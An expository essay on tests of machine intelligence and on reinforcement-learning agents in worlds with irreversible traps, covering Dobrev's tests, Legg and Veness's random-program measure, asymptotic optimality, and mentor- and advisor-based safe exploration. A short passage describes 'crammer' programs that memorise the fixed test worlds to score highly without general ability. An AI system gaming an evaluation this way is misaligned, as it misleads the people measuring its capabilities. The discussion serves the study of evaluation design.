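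One early test avoided traps by not letting the agent influence anything. In the C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a co-author proposed in 1998, the task is to continue sequences of letters such as a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) report that people's C-test scores correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. A wrong answer can't do lasting damage, but the test can't show whether a program explores well or plans ahead. Dobrev calls a program that only makes predictions an "observer" and says it solves only half of the problem, because it has to understand the world but not act in it.

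Tests that let the agent act need some way to deal with bad worlds. Dobrev designed one such test in 2005 and another in 2018. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed rules for choosing worlds, and Shane Legg and Joel Veness built a test from random programs in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They made different choices:

| Test | World hangs | No moves left | World ignores the agent | World traps the agent |
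|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobrev, 2005 | forced draw | can't happen | kept | kept |
| Dobrev, 2018 | move undone | remaining games lost | some discarded | often kept |
| Hernández-Orallo and Dowe | slow worlds count as more complex | excluded | excluded | kept if rewards can still vary |
| Legg and Veness | discarded | can't happen | some discarded | kept |

### Dobrev's first test

The worlds in Dobrev's 2005 test are Turing machines of size 20 or less. The size is the number of internal states plus the number of rules we would have to delete to remove all chance from the machine. If the tape uses five symbols, a machine with 20 states needs 100 rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each rule specifies a new state, a symbol to write and a direction to move, which gives 20 · 5 · 2 = 200 possibilities. So there are 200¹⁰⁰ deterministic machines of this size, or about 10²³⁰. Dobrev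 proposes testing a program in a random sample of worlds, with 100 games in each.

TD5, the brute-force program, has the highest possible average, but it has far too many strategies to compare. Even with only two actions and two observations, a ten-step strategy must specify an action after each of 1,023 possible sequences of observations, so there are 2¹⁰²³ strategies, or about 10³⁰⁸.

Dobrev considered defining AI as any program whose average is within 0.1 of TD5's. But nobody can calculate TD5's average, so nobody could check whether a program qualified. He instead assumed that TD5's average was about 0.8 and set the pass mark at 0.7. If the true average is below 0.7, no program can pass, and he says he would then lower the mark.

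His guess may well be too high. For every world, there is another of the same size with victory and loss swapped. The worlds that ignore the agent therefore give every program an average of exactly ½. If they make up a share u of the total, TD5's average is at most

u · ½ + (1 − u) · 1 = 1 − u/2.

TD5 can average 0.8 only if at most 40% of the worlds ignore the agent, and 0.7 only if at most 60% do. In 2018 Dobrev said that as few as two or three in 1,000 randomly generated worlds might be interesting. We can't apply this figure directly to the 2005 test, because by 2018 he had redesigned the machines and had also rejected worlds for other reasons. But if 99% of the 2005 worlds ignored the agent, TD5 would average at most 0.505, and no program would count as AI.

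Dobrev also sketched a more sensible program, TD6, which looks for the simplest deterministic machine that would have produced its life so far and uses that machine to plan a few steps ahead. He had written a similar program in 1993 to predict sequences of numbers. The earlier program worked only for very simple machines, because the search became impossibly long with more than about five states, and the test worlds can have 20.

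### What to do when a world hangs

When a machine hangs in the 2005 test, the examiner interrupts it, awards a draw and puts it back in its starting state, but leaves the tape as it is. In April 2013 Dobrev compared this to unplugging a computer without shutting it down. Whatever the machine had half-written on its tape could make its later behaviour hard to understand, and since nobody clears the tape between games, one unlucky action could affect the rest of the agent's life.

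He solved this by treating any action that makes the machine hang as an *incorrect move*. The examiner restores the tape to its state before the move, tells the agent that the move was incorrect, and lets it choose again. The attempt doesn't lower the agent's score or use up a step of its life. The agent isn't allowed to repeat an incorrect move until it has made a correct one, so it can't keep trying the same move forever.

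Dobrev compares trying actions that make the machine hang to feeling your way through a dark room, where you can't push your hand through a wall but find out where it is by trying. If 99 of 100 possible actions would make the machine hang, the agent can try all 99 and then take the remaining one, having lost nothing. An action that makes the machine hang therefore can't be a fatal error, but an action that the machine processes normally can be.

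If every action makes the machine hang, the agent has reached a blind alley and "dies". Dobrev first assumed that this never happens, because nobody can learn from their own death. Later in the same paper he accepted that a random machine may reach such a state. He also distinguishes death from a fatal error. Under his 2018 scoring, an agent that was going to lose all its remaining games anyway loses nothing by dying. An agent can also make a fatal error and go on living, if it enters a trap where it can still move but never win.

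He suggests that preferring situations with many possible moves would help an agent avoid death. Chess players try to keep their pieces mobile, and he thinks people seek money and power partly because these give them more choices. This preference could help an agent that has never come close to death, but it wouldn't help the agent avoid a trap in which every move is possible and none helps.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe deal with slow worlds by counting delay as complexity. They define a world's complexity as the length of its program in bits plus the logarithm of the longest time it takes to respond. With base-2 logarithms, a world that takes up to 1,024 computation steps to respond is ten bits more complex than a world with an equally long program that always responds in one step. If each extra bit halves a world's weight, the slow world has 1/1,024 of the weight of the fast one. But to find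 the longest delay, the examiner has to consider every sequence of actions the agent might take during the test.

Legg and Veness discard a program if it ever needs more than 1,000 steps of computation to respond. They designed their worlds to make this rare, and about 90% of the programs stay within the limit. But a program might hang only if the agent takes one unusual sequence of actions, and a trial run may not reveal this.

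### Throwing out useless worlds

For his 2018 test, Dobrev wanted worlds with more structure, so he gave the machines several tapes, up to 1,000 states, and reusable subprograms. He also removed the built-in randomness, because what earlier games leave on the tape already makes a machine behave differently from game to game.

Most randomly generated machines are still useless as test worlds. In some the agent always wins or always loses, and in others the first move leads to a blind alley. Dobrev filters them with a trial life in which a random agent must avoid blind alleys, win at least once, lose at least once and have no more than ten results imposed by the time limit. A world where the agent's actions have no effect can still pass if its results include both victories and losses. If two or three worlds in 1,000 pass, he must generate about 330,000 to 500,000 to find the 1,000 he needs.

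This filter also removes worlds that are merely difficult. Suppose the agent must get ten two-way choices right to win a game. A random agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning each game, and about a 62% chance of winning at least once in 1,000 games. If a win takes 20 correct choices, the chance of winning at least once falls to about 0.1%. Dobrev would almost always discard the harder world, although a program that learned to win there would show more intelligence than one that succeeded in the easier world.

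The time limit in the 2018 rules is meant to discourage delay. If a game has no result after 1,000 moves, the agent gets a draw, and after another 1,000 without a result, it gets a loss. Because of these losses and the games an agent loses by dying early, random play scores less than ½. In March 2013 Dobrev had given ½ as the IQ of the most stupid program possible, reasoning that a program could do worse only by trying to lose.

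### Programs that memorise the test

Dobrev defines two scores for each program. Its *Global IQ* is its average over all the interesting worlds, weighted by how likely his method is to generate each one. There are far too many worlds for anyone to calculate this average. The program's *Local IQ* is its average over the 1,000 test worlds, which are the same for every program.

If the 1,000 worlds were independent, the standard error of the Local IQ would be at most 0.5/√1,000, or about 0.016, so a program with a Global IQ of 0.69 could pass the 0.7 mark by luck. The worlds aren't quite independent, because Dobrev saves time by making each machine from the previous one, changing a few special states and ten others. He argues that these changes are enough, because a machine uses only a small share of its states and the changes bring different ones into use.

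Fixing the worlds also makes it possible to cheat. A *crammer* is a program written specially for the 1,000 test worlds. The worlds are deterministic, so it can store a series of winning moves for each one. It gets a high Local IQ, but its Global IQ is low because it has no winning moves stored for other worlds. In 2013, Dobrev had compared such programs to students who memorise the answers to every possible exam question.

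An examiner who suspects that a program is a crammer can test it in another 1,000 worlds. But the method for generating worlds is public, so someone could use it to prepare a crammer for the next batch too. The examiner would have to keep part of the procedure secret, such as the number that starts the random number generator. In 2013 Dobrev suggested choosing the shortest and most efficient of the programs that pass. A crammer needs more stored answers for each new world, so with enough worlds it becomes longer than a program that can learn.

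Dobrev never scored a program with either test. In 2018 he wrote that he had no candidate programs to try. He also hadn't written the program that would run the test, and suggested that a student could do it as a course project. Until it was written, he couldn't say exactly what random play would score. He also suggested using the test to breed AI, by repeatedly combining the programs with the highest IQs and deleting those with the lowest. He preferred to write the AI by hand, because we wouldn't understand how a bred program worked, which would make it harder to control.

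### Can the agent still change its reward?

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted worlds that could show differences between agents. They considered requiring that the agent can always recover from a bad decision, but thought this was too strict. They argue that in many real environments we don't get a second chance, and that agents that always get one tend to become greedier and less reflective. They also suspect that worlds where the agent can always recover are easier to learn.

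They require instead that the agent can always affect its reward, which excludes heaven and hell. A deterministic world is *n-actions reward-sensitive* if, after any sequence of actions, the agent has two continuations of the same length, at most n actions, that lead to different total rewards.

It doesn't exclude all fatal errors, however, and it can exclude worlds that have none. The earlier examples show this when n is 10:

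| World | Contains a fatal error | Reward-sensitive within 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Heaven or hell | yes | no |
| Town with a boat to the east island | yes | yes |
| Town with a 100-step ditch | no | no |
| Town with two jobs and no boats | no | yes |

An agent on the east island can earn 0.6 by working or nothing by switching jobs, so its choices still affect its reward. It can never again earn the 0.8 it could have earned in the town, but the condition doesn't compare the two places. In the ditch, the agent gets nothing for the next ten steps whatever it does, so the town fails the condition even though the agent will get out. If we raised n to 101, the town would pass.

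Trivial differences also satisfy the condition. A hell where the agent can choose between rewards of 0 and 0.001 is reward-sensitive, although the choice hardly matters. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention that we could require a minimum difference. A minimum of, say, 0.5 would exclude this hell, but the island would still pass.

Some familiar games don't meet the condition. In draughts, a player can reach a position where every move loses against a good opponent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest changing the scoring so that losing in 45 moves scores higher than losing in 25. The player still can't avoid losing, but the examiner can tell good play from bad until the end.

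These rules cast doubt on Dobrev's suspicion that *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) kept to one kind of labyrinth game to avoid fatal errors. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had explicitly accepted that a wrong door might lead an agent somewhere it could never leave. They excluded heaven and hell because an examiner learns nothing more about an agent once it is there.

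### Twenty people against a learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) used the labyrinth game to compare people with a program. They gave the same kind of test to 20 staff and PhD students from a university department and to *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation and updates its estimates as rewards arrive.

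Each person played in seven labyrinths of three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around each labyrinth in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player could see the whole labyrinth but had to work out which character was which. The smallest labyrinth allowed 20 moves and the largest 80, with a total of 350 across all seven. At about four seconds per move, the test took a little over 20 minutes.

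Rewards ran from −1 to 1, and the expected average reward for an agent that moved at random was 0. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). Both did worse when the pattern was more complex. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.26 for the people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

By Dobrev's 2004 standard, Q-learning coped no worse than a human in these worlds. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test probably wasn't general enough to show the real difference.

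The comparison also favoured the program in some ways. Before the test, the researchers tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning, each in 1,000 practice sessions of 10,000 steps, and chose the best. The people had no comparable preparation, but they could remember earlier labyrinths, while Q-learning started afresh in each one.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues think the main problem may be the choice of worlds. Good and Evil followed a fixed pattern and never reacted to the player, so social skills were no use. Simple patterns were also much more common than complex ones, and the players had little chance to build up knowledge and use it later. The researchers weren't sure that harder labyrinths or longer lives would help, since people already found some patterns very difficult and Q-learning benefits from more time.

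The labyrinths may also have contained traps. The links between cells were random, so a player might be unable to return to a cell after leaving it. In principle, a player could get stuck in a cell that neither Good nor Evil ever visited, where the reward would always be 0. The full version of the test excludes such situations, but Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't describe a check for them in their simplified version.

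### Ten thousand random programs

Legg and Veness scored several programs. They wrote their worlds in BF, a programming language with only eight instructions, and added a ninth that produces a random symbol. They created each world by picking instructions at random until they picked the one that ends the program. Each extra instruction makes a particular program less likely, so simple worlds come up more often without anyone calculating their complexity.

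At each step, the program receives the agent's latest action and a record of earlier ones, and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Legg and Veness discard programs that never read the agent's actions or never produce any output. A program can still read an action without using it, so in some of the remaining worlds the agent's actions have no effect.

These worlds don't favour any agent, because Legg and Veness run each program twice, once with its rewards as they are and once with their signs reversed. A world that gives 50 at every step is cancelled by one that gives −50. An agent that acts at random also scores 0 on average, so 0 is a natural starting point for the scale.

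In lives of 100,000 steps, the agents came out in the order that Legg and Veness expected:

| Rank | Agent | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | approximates Hutter's AIXI by learning a model of the world and planning with it |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | a version of Q-learning that adjusts its own learning rate |
| 3 | Q(λ) | a more general version of Q-learning |
| 4 | Q(0) | simple Q-learning |
| 5 | Freq | usually repeats the action with the best average reward so far and ignores what it sees |
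| 6 | Random | acts at random |

They tested each agent in 10,000 worlds, except for MC-AIXI, which needed much more computation. The agents' scores fell in shorter lives. The other agents stayed in the same order, but MC-AIXI dropped relative to them because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Attempts to make it equally good in short lives failed. Which agent ranked as the most intelligent therefore depended on the length of the life, even when the worlds were the same.

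Legg and Veness made small changes to see whether the results depended on the details. They used 2, 10 or 20 tape symbols instead of 5, gave the agent more to observe and changed the order of the output. The results stayed broadly the same. Discounting had a similar effect to shortening the agent's life.

But all these worlds were written in one language, BF, and Legg and Veness say that this may be the most worrying problem with the measure. They take some comfort in BF being the first language they tried, since this makes it less likely that they had found an unusually favourable one. They also acknowledge that experiments can show only that an intelligence test's scores look sensible, not that the test is correct.

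The random programs varied greatly in difficulty. Almost 40% had ten instructions or fewer, and those with fewer than five weren't very interesting. Legg and Veness found many programs incomprehensible once they reached about 30 instructions. Dobrev's 2004 definition would have excluded such worlds if people couldn't cope in them, but in this test they count towards the score.

Legg and Veness don't check for fatal errors either. A world's program can calculate rewards from the record of earlier actions, so some worlds may punish a mistake for a long time. Any lives ruined this way count towards the average, as Dobrev later recommended. The sensible ranking suggests that fatal errors didn't spoil the test, but that is only weak support for Dobrev's view, because nobody measured how many of the worlds contained a fatal error.

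## Can an agent learn in a world where some errors are fatal?

If a test includes worlds with fatal errors, no agent can keep its regret low in all of them. But perhaps it is enough to ask that the agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, turn this idea into two definitions. As before, V\*(hₜ) is the highest value still open to the agent after history hₜ. Let V^π(hₜ) be the value it will actually get if it follows its policy π. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class of worlds if, in every one of them,

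V\*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞.

An agent is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over the first n steps tends to 0 as n grows. Such an agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its life they take up shrinks toward 0.

### The agent on the rock

Now suppose the harbour, where work gives 0.8 per step, has only one boat and the agent doesn't know where it goes. The boat always goes to the rock, where every action gives 0 forever.

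If the agent boards the boat at the first step, both terms of the gap are 0 from then on. The gap compares the agent with the best policy after the same history, which already includes the boat trip, and even the best policy gets nothing on the rock. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that deliberately went to hell would count as optimal. They think this is unavoidable for learning agents in worlds where some errors can't be undone.

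An agent that always works also has a gap of 0 in this world. But the definition covers a whole class of worlds, and in one of them the boat goes to a port that pays 1 forever. There, an agent that stays ashore is 0.2 below the best value at every step. So the agent that never boards fails the definition even if it lives in the world with the rock, while the agent stranded on the rock satisfies it.

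Asymptotic optimality is still hard to achieve. Lattimore and Hutter show that if the discounting is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every computable deterministic world. A strongly optimal policy would eventually have to stop making long experiments, but in some other world one more long experiment would have led to more reward. A weakly optimal policy exists for ordinary discounting, but no program can compute it. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), no weakly optimal policy exists. The agent's horizon then grows in proportion to its age, so each useful experiment takes up a fixed share of its life.

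A randomized policy can do better, because it can keep experimenting forever while its chance of experimenting at any given step shrinks to 0. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents such an agent, called Inq.

Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal policy illustrates the effect of such experiments in the harbour. It usually acts optimally for the first world on its list that fits its experience, but at step n it has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of about log n random actions. It starts only about 14 bursts in its first million steps, on average, but each random action has a 50% chance of putting the agent on the boat. Even if every burst lasted a single step, the agent's chance of still being in the harbour after a million steps would be less than 0.1%.

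### Why curiosity kills

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that any agent has this fault if it is strongly asymptotically optimal in every world whose probabilities a program can compute.

Cohen and colleagues call an event *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable situation keeps recurring and some computable plan, started in that situation, always has at least a fixed chance ε of causing the event within a fixed number of steps. They prove that, with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible. The paper's title refers to one such event, the destruction of the agent.

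To see how the proof works, suppose the boat usually brings the agent back after one unpaid step, but has a 1% chance of leaving it on the rock. The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent makes a certain number of trips, say 50, and then stays ashore forever.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical except that the 51st trip leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes this trip, so it has the same experience in both worlds and behaves in the same way.
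3. In the second world, the agent could get a value close to 1 at any time by boarding, but it gets at most 0.8. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal there.
4. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore never stops making trips. Its chance of surviving 500 of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is 0.

Cohen and colleagues call the general form of this result the "Try Everything" lemma. It covers any computable plan of any length, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

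The third step needs the No Heaven assumption, that the value of the agent's future doesn't approach 1 in its actual world. If work in the harbour gave a reward of 1 instead of 0.8, the boat could offer nothing better and the agent could safely ignore it. This wouldn't have protected any of the asymptotically optimal agents known in 2020, which all try everything anyway, according to Cohen and colleagues.

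Under the theorem, the agent can survive only by losing access to the rock, as it would if it burned the boat before its first trip. Cohen and colleagues count this as being "incapacitated". They argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose every means of destroying itself only by losing most of its other abilities too, although they admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program. The word doesn't suit the harbour either, because the agent could burn the boat and go on earning 0.8.

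They prove the same thing for weakly optimal agents when the event is accessible in a fixed share of all steps. If the boat sailed only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a weakly optimal agent with ordinary discounting could never board it. However much the agent missed, the gap between its value and the best possible value would be large only around the sailings, which make up a vanishing share of its life.

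An agent can also survive by giving up asymptotic optimality. AIXI does this, because it experiments only when it expects the experiment to be worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the point with a simplified agent. Action 0 always pays ½. Action 1 pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never pays. With γ = 0.9, trying action 1 at the very start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it never pays rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most

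(102/103) · 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

so the agent stops trying. It may be missing a reward of 1 per step for the rest of its life, and it will never find out. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

The theorem supports Dobrev's 2004 restriction to good worlds, because it shows how little can be guaranteed about a learner once fatal errors are possible. But trying everything does no lasting harm in a good world, so a program can pass his test by doing exactly what would destroy it elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues similarly criticize research that assumes every mistake is repairable. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but one designed for a world without traps may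 fail completely in a world that has them.

### Judging an agent by the history it reached

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) consider agents that never stop learning. They reject the usual assumption that an agent can return to earlier states, and they build their evaluation around the fact that the past can't be undone. They point out that a person can't return to the moment before reading a particular sentence.

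Bowling and Elelimy therefore assume almost nothing about the world. A world is any rule that takes the whole history so far and the agent's next action, and gives the probability of each possible next observation. What remains of the world after a history h is then also a world. The agent therefore faces a new world at every step, and they want to know how well it is adapted to each.

To measure this, they choose a set of *deviations*, which are systematic changes to the agent's policy. One simple deviation is to replace whatever the agent would do with a fixed rule, such as "always work". Let G(hₜ) be the discounted reward the agent can expect over the next H steps after history hₜ, and let G_φ(hₜ) be what it could expect if it applied deviation φ from then on. The agent's regret for not deviating is

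(1/T) · Σ [G_φ(hₜ) − G(hₜ)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

An agent is *hindsight rational* if this regret tends to 0 for every deviation in the set. Rewards from before step t are the same with or without the deviation, so they cancel.

A past mistake cancels in the same way. Suppose the agent boards the boat to the rock at step 1, with γ = 0.95. Always working would have been worth 0.8/(1 − 0.95) = 16 more than boarding at that step, but the difference is zero at every later step because there is no paid work on the rock. After a million steps, the average regret is 16/1,000,000 = 0.000016. By the ordinary definition, the agent's total regret is about 800,000.

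So this measure, like asymptotic optimality, fails to account for traps. It is a weaker standard, since it compares the agent with a chosen set of alternatives rather than the best possible policy, but it may be no safer to satisfy. Bowling and Elelimy address the objection that nobody can know what a deviation would have earned. They note that the agent can estimate this from its own experience if its policy is random enough. But the agent has to board sometimes to estimate what "always board" would have earned.

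Bowling and Elelimy also concede that their measure can't rank agents. An agent on the rock soon has almost no regret, while an agent in a town may have a lot while it is still looking for the better job. This doesn't make the first agent better, because the two are judged in different worlds. *Policy regret* avoids the problem by considering what would have happened if the alternative policy had been followed from the beginning, but an agent that lives only once can't find that out. Bowling and Elelimy suggest using their measure to judge whether an agent is adapting well, and accept that benchmarks may still need expected rewards. A definition like Dobrev's has to compare a program with a human, so it can't use a measure that ignores how each reached its current situation.

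### A mentor who does the exploring

None of these agents can learn about a trap without entering it. Cohen and colleagues give their agent, Mentee, a mentor to learn from. When Mentee uses what it already knows, it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs. When it explores, the mentor picks the action.

Mentee is more likely to call on the mentor when it expects to learn more from it. Its initial uncertainty has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its chance of calling on the mentor tends to 0. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, if Mentee's effective horizon stays bounded, the value of its future eventually at least matches what the mentor could get from the same position. The mentor needn't be an expert, and Mentee may end up doing better than the mentor.

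This makes Mentee's exploration as safe as the mentor, but its other actions can still be unsafe. Suppose Mentee believes there is an 85% chance that the boat goes to the port and a 15% chance that it goes to the rock. Boarding is then worth about 0.85 and working 0.8, so it boards without asking. Seeing the mentor refuse the boat many times wouldn't change this, because Mentee uses the mentor's choices only to predict the mentor, and updates its beliefs about the world only from observations and rewards. The guarantee would still hold if Mentee ended up on the rock, because the mentor couldn't do any better there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe.

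### An advisor who never enters a trap

Kosoy closes this gap by letting the agent draw conclusions from what its advisor does and doesn't do. In each round, the agent either acts by itself or delegates the choice to the advisor, and then sees what the advisor did and what happened. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it. The world has finitely many states and actions. The agent can see which state it is in and knows the reward in each state.

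The advisor has to be what Kosoy calls *ε-sane*, which requires two things. It must never take an action that lowers the best attainable long-run value, and in every state it must have a greater than ε chance of taking an action that is optimal for a sufficiently patient agent. Its other actions can be poor, as long as they are safe.

The algorithm works like this:

1. Give all hypotheses equal probability and divide life into intervals of equal length.
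2. At the start of each interval, pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, and plan to act optimally for it.
3. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it. If not, delegate.
4. Update the probabilities after each step, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.
5. If the chosen hypothesis has been discarded, take any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegate if there isn't one.

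Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about the harbour. Under the first, the boat goes to the rock and the advisor always works. Under the second, the boat goes to the port and the advisor boards 10% of the time. Working passes the check because the advisor might work in either case, but boarding fails because no sane advisor would board a boat to the rock. So whenever the agent wants to board, it delegates to the advisor.

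If the boat goes to the port, the advisor will probably board before long and take the agent there. If it goes to the rock, the advisor works every time, and each refusal to board makes the port less likely. With η = 0.01, the agent discards the port after 44 refusals, since 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01, and then works without asking again. The agent settles this heaven-or-hell choice without risking hell, but if the boat does go to the port, there is about a 1% chance that the agent gives up on it.

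The agent takes a small risk each time it discards an unlikely hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, the agent may later judge a fatal action to be safe. Kosoy shows that the chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), so lowering η limits the danger but makes the agent delegate more.

Kosoy uses regret in the ordinary sense, so it includes the full loss from entering a trap. With scores scaled from 0 to 1 and suitable choices of η and the interval length, the regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^¼. The number of delegations grows only like (1 − γ)^(−¼), except with a small probability. If the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grows from ten thousand steps to a hundred million, the regret bound falls by a factor of ten and the number of delegations rises by the same factor. The agent can't delegate forever, because each delegation is expected to provide some minimum amount of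 information and it needs only a limited amount to identify its world.

The constants are less encouraging because they grow roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. Even with only the two hypotheses about the harbour, if we set a constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified to 1, the bound falls below 0.1 only when the horizon is nearly six million steps. The settings also depend on γ, so the agent has to know in advance how far ahead to look.

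Always delegating wouldn't guarantee low regret. If an agent has ten jobs to choose from and none is a trap, an advisor that picks one at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would earn the average pay forever. Kosoy's agent uses the advisor to learn which actions are safe, and learns from its own experience which are best.

### Asking only in unfamiliar places

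Plaut and colleagues object that a finite list of states is unrealistic, because a real agent never sees exactly the same state twice. They allow infinitely many states, which we can picture as points in n-dimensional space. The agent sees its state but never its reward. At any step it can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in that state.

Plaut and colleagues require the mentor to follow a fixed rule from a known class of policies, and the class must be simple enough to learn from examples. The mentor doesn't have to be safe or optimal. They also assume *local generalization*. Suppose the agent does in one state what the mentor did in another. The probabilities of what happens next then differ from those under the mentor's own choice in the agent's state by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states. If the states are patients, for example, advice about one patient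 mostly carries over to a very similar patient.

In its simplest form, for two actions, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Keep a weighted collection of policies the mentor might be following, and let them propose an action by a weighted random vote.
2. Look through the unfamiliar states where the agent has asked for help before, and find the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action.
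3. If it is farther away than a threshold, ask the mentor and do what the mentor does. Remember the state and the answer.
4. If it is close enough, take the proposed action.
5. At randomly chosen steps, ask the mentor in any case and reduce the weight of every policy that would have answered differently.

In the harbour, the agent has no earlier states to go by, so it asks the mentor. If the mentor works, the agent works. It may later propose boarding, but it can't board by itself until it has seen the mentor board in a similar state, so it asks again and works again.

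Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor when both start from the same state and each lives its own life. If the mentor works and the agent boards the boat to the rock, its regret grows by 0.8 at every step. If T is the length of life, they prove that both the regret and the number of questions are at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from a logarithm and some constants. Both therefore become negligible compared with T, but this can take a very long time:

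| Dimensions | Share of steps, T = 1 million | Share of steps, T = 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

The first row shows where the bound comes from, taking L as 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms. For a life of a million steps in one dimension, the distance threshold is 0.001, and the vote proposes an action the mentor wouldn't take about 32 times. These proposals do no harm in unfamiliar states, because the agent asks the mentor instead of acting on them. In familiar states, each one changes the odds of what happens next by at most 0.001, so the total extra risk over the whole life is about 0.032. Each error could ruin all the remaining steps, so we multiply by a million to get a regret of about 32,000, or 3.2% of T.

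Because of this multiplication, an ordinary learning guarantee wouldn't be enough. Even a tiny constant risk per step would eventually ruin the agent, so the total risk over a whole life has to shrink as lives get longer.

Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It needs many questions and a lot of computation, and the agent must measure perfectly how similar two states are. Recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem.

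The three methods promise rather different things:

| | Mentee | Delegation | Asking in unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | any computable world | a finite list, each with finitely many states | infinitely many states, with local generalization |
| What the mentor must do | avoid traps, if exploration is to be safe | never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | follow a fixed rule from a known class |
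| The agent eventually does about as well as | the mentor, starting from wherever the agent is | an optimal agent, starting from the beginning | the mentor, starting from the beginning |

The last column implies that if the boat goes to the port but the mentor never boards, the agent will work for 0.8 forever and have no regret. If the mentor boards a boat to the rock, the agent will follow and still have no regret. Kosoy gets a stronger guarantee by requiring more of the advisor.

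### Whose success is it?

Kosoy treats the advisor as part of the world. Formally, her result is about a single agent in a world where one of the available actions is "delegate". This amounts to a new rule about which worlds are admissible. Unlike Dobrev in 2004, Kosoy admits worlds with fatal errors if they also contain somebody who never makes those errors and the agent knows this. The warning light that might suddenly change its meaning would break her rule, because it could no longer serve as a sane advisor.

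The agent's trust in its advisor is a form of prior knowledge. Kosoy argues that no agent can avoid traps without prior knowledge of some kind. People already have this knowledge for any task they can do, and she considers it easier to let an agent ask them than to write down everything they know.

If the mentor is a human, Plaut and colleagues' guarantee looks much like Dobrev's requirement that a program cope no worse than a human. It holds even in worlds with heaven-or-hell choices, where, as we saw, a program can match a human only by choosing as the human would. This program does that by asking the human. But a program that asked at every step and always obeyed would match the human perfectly without learning anything, so the reward is little evidence of learning unless we also count the questions.

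Even the number of questions an agent asks can mislead us about how much it depends on its mentor. Suppose an agent asks once, before choosing between heaven and hell, and then receives a reward of 1 on each of the next million steps. It acts alone 99.9999% of the time, but its whole advantage over guessing comes from the mentor's one answer. A program that can only repeat the mentor's last action would score just as well.

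We can separate the agent's contribution from the mentor's by giving different agents the same mentor, or by comparing an agent with its mentor. Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a grid of 100 cells. Some cells had dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time, and others had traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee called on its mentor in about 7% of steps.

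That comparison is uneven because the other agents had nobody to tell them where the traps were. Mentee also earned more than its mentor, which is better evidence of its own ability. The mentor already avoided every trap, so Mentee could do better only by finding the dispensers and going back to them.
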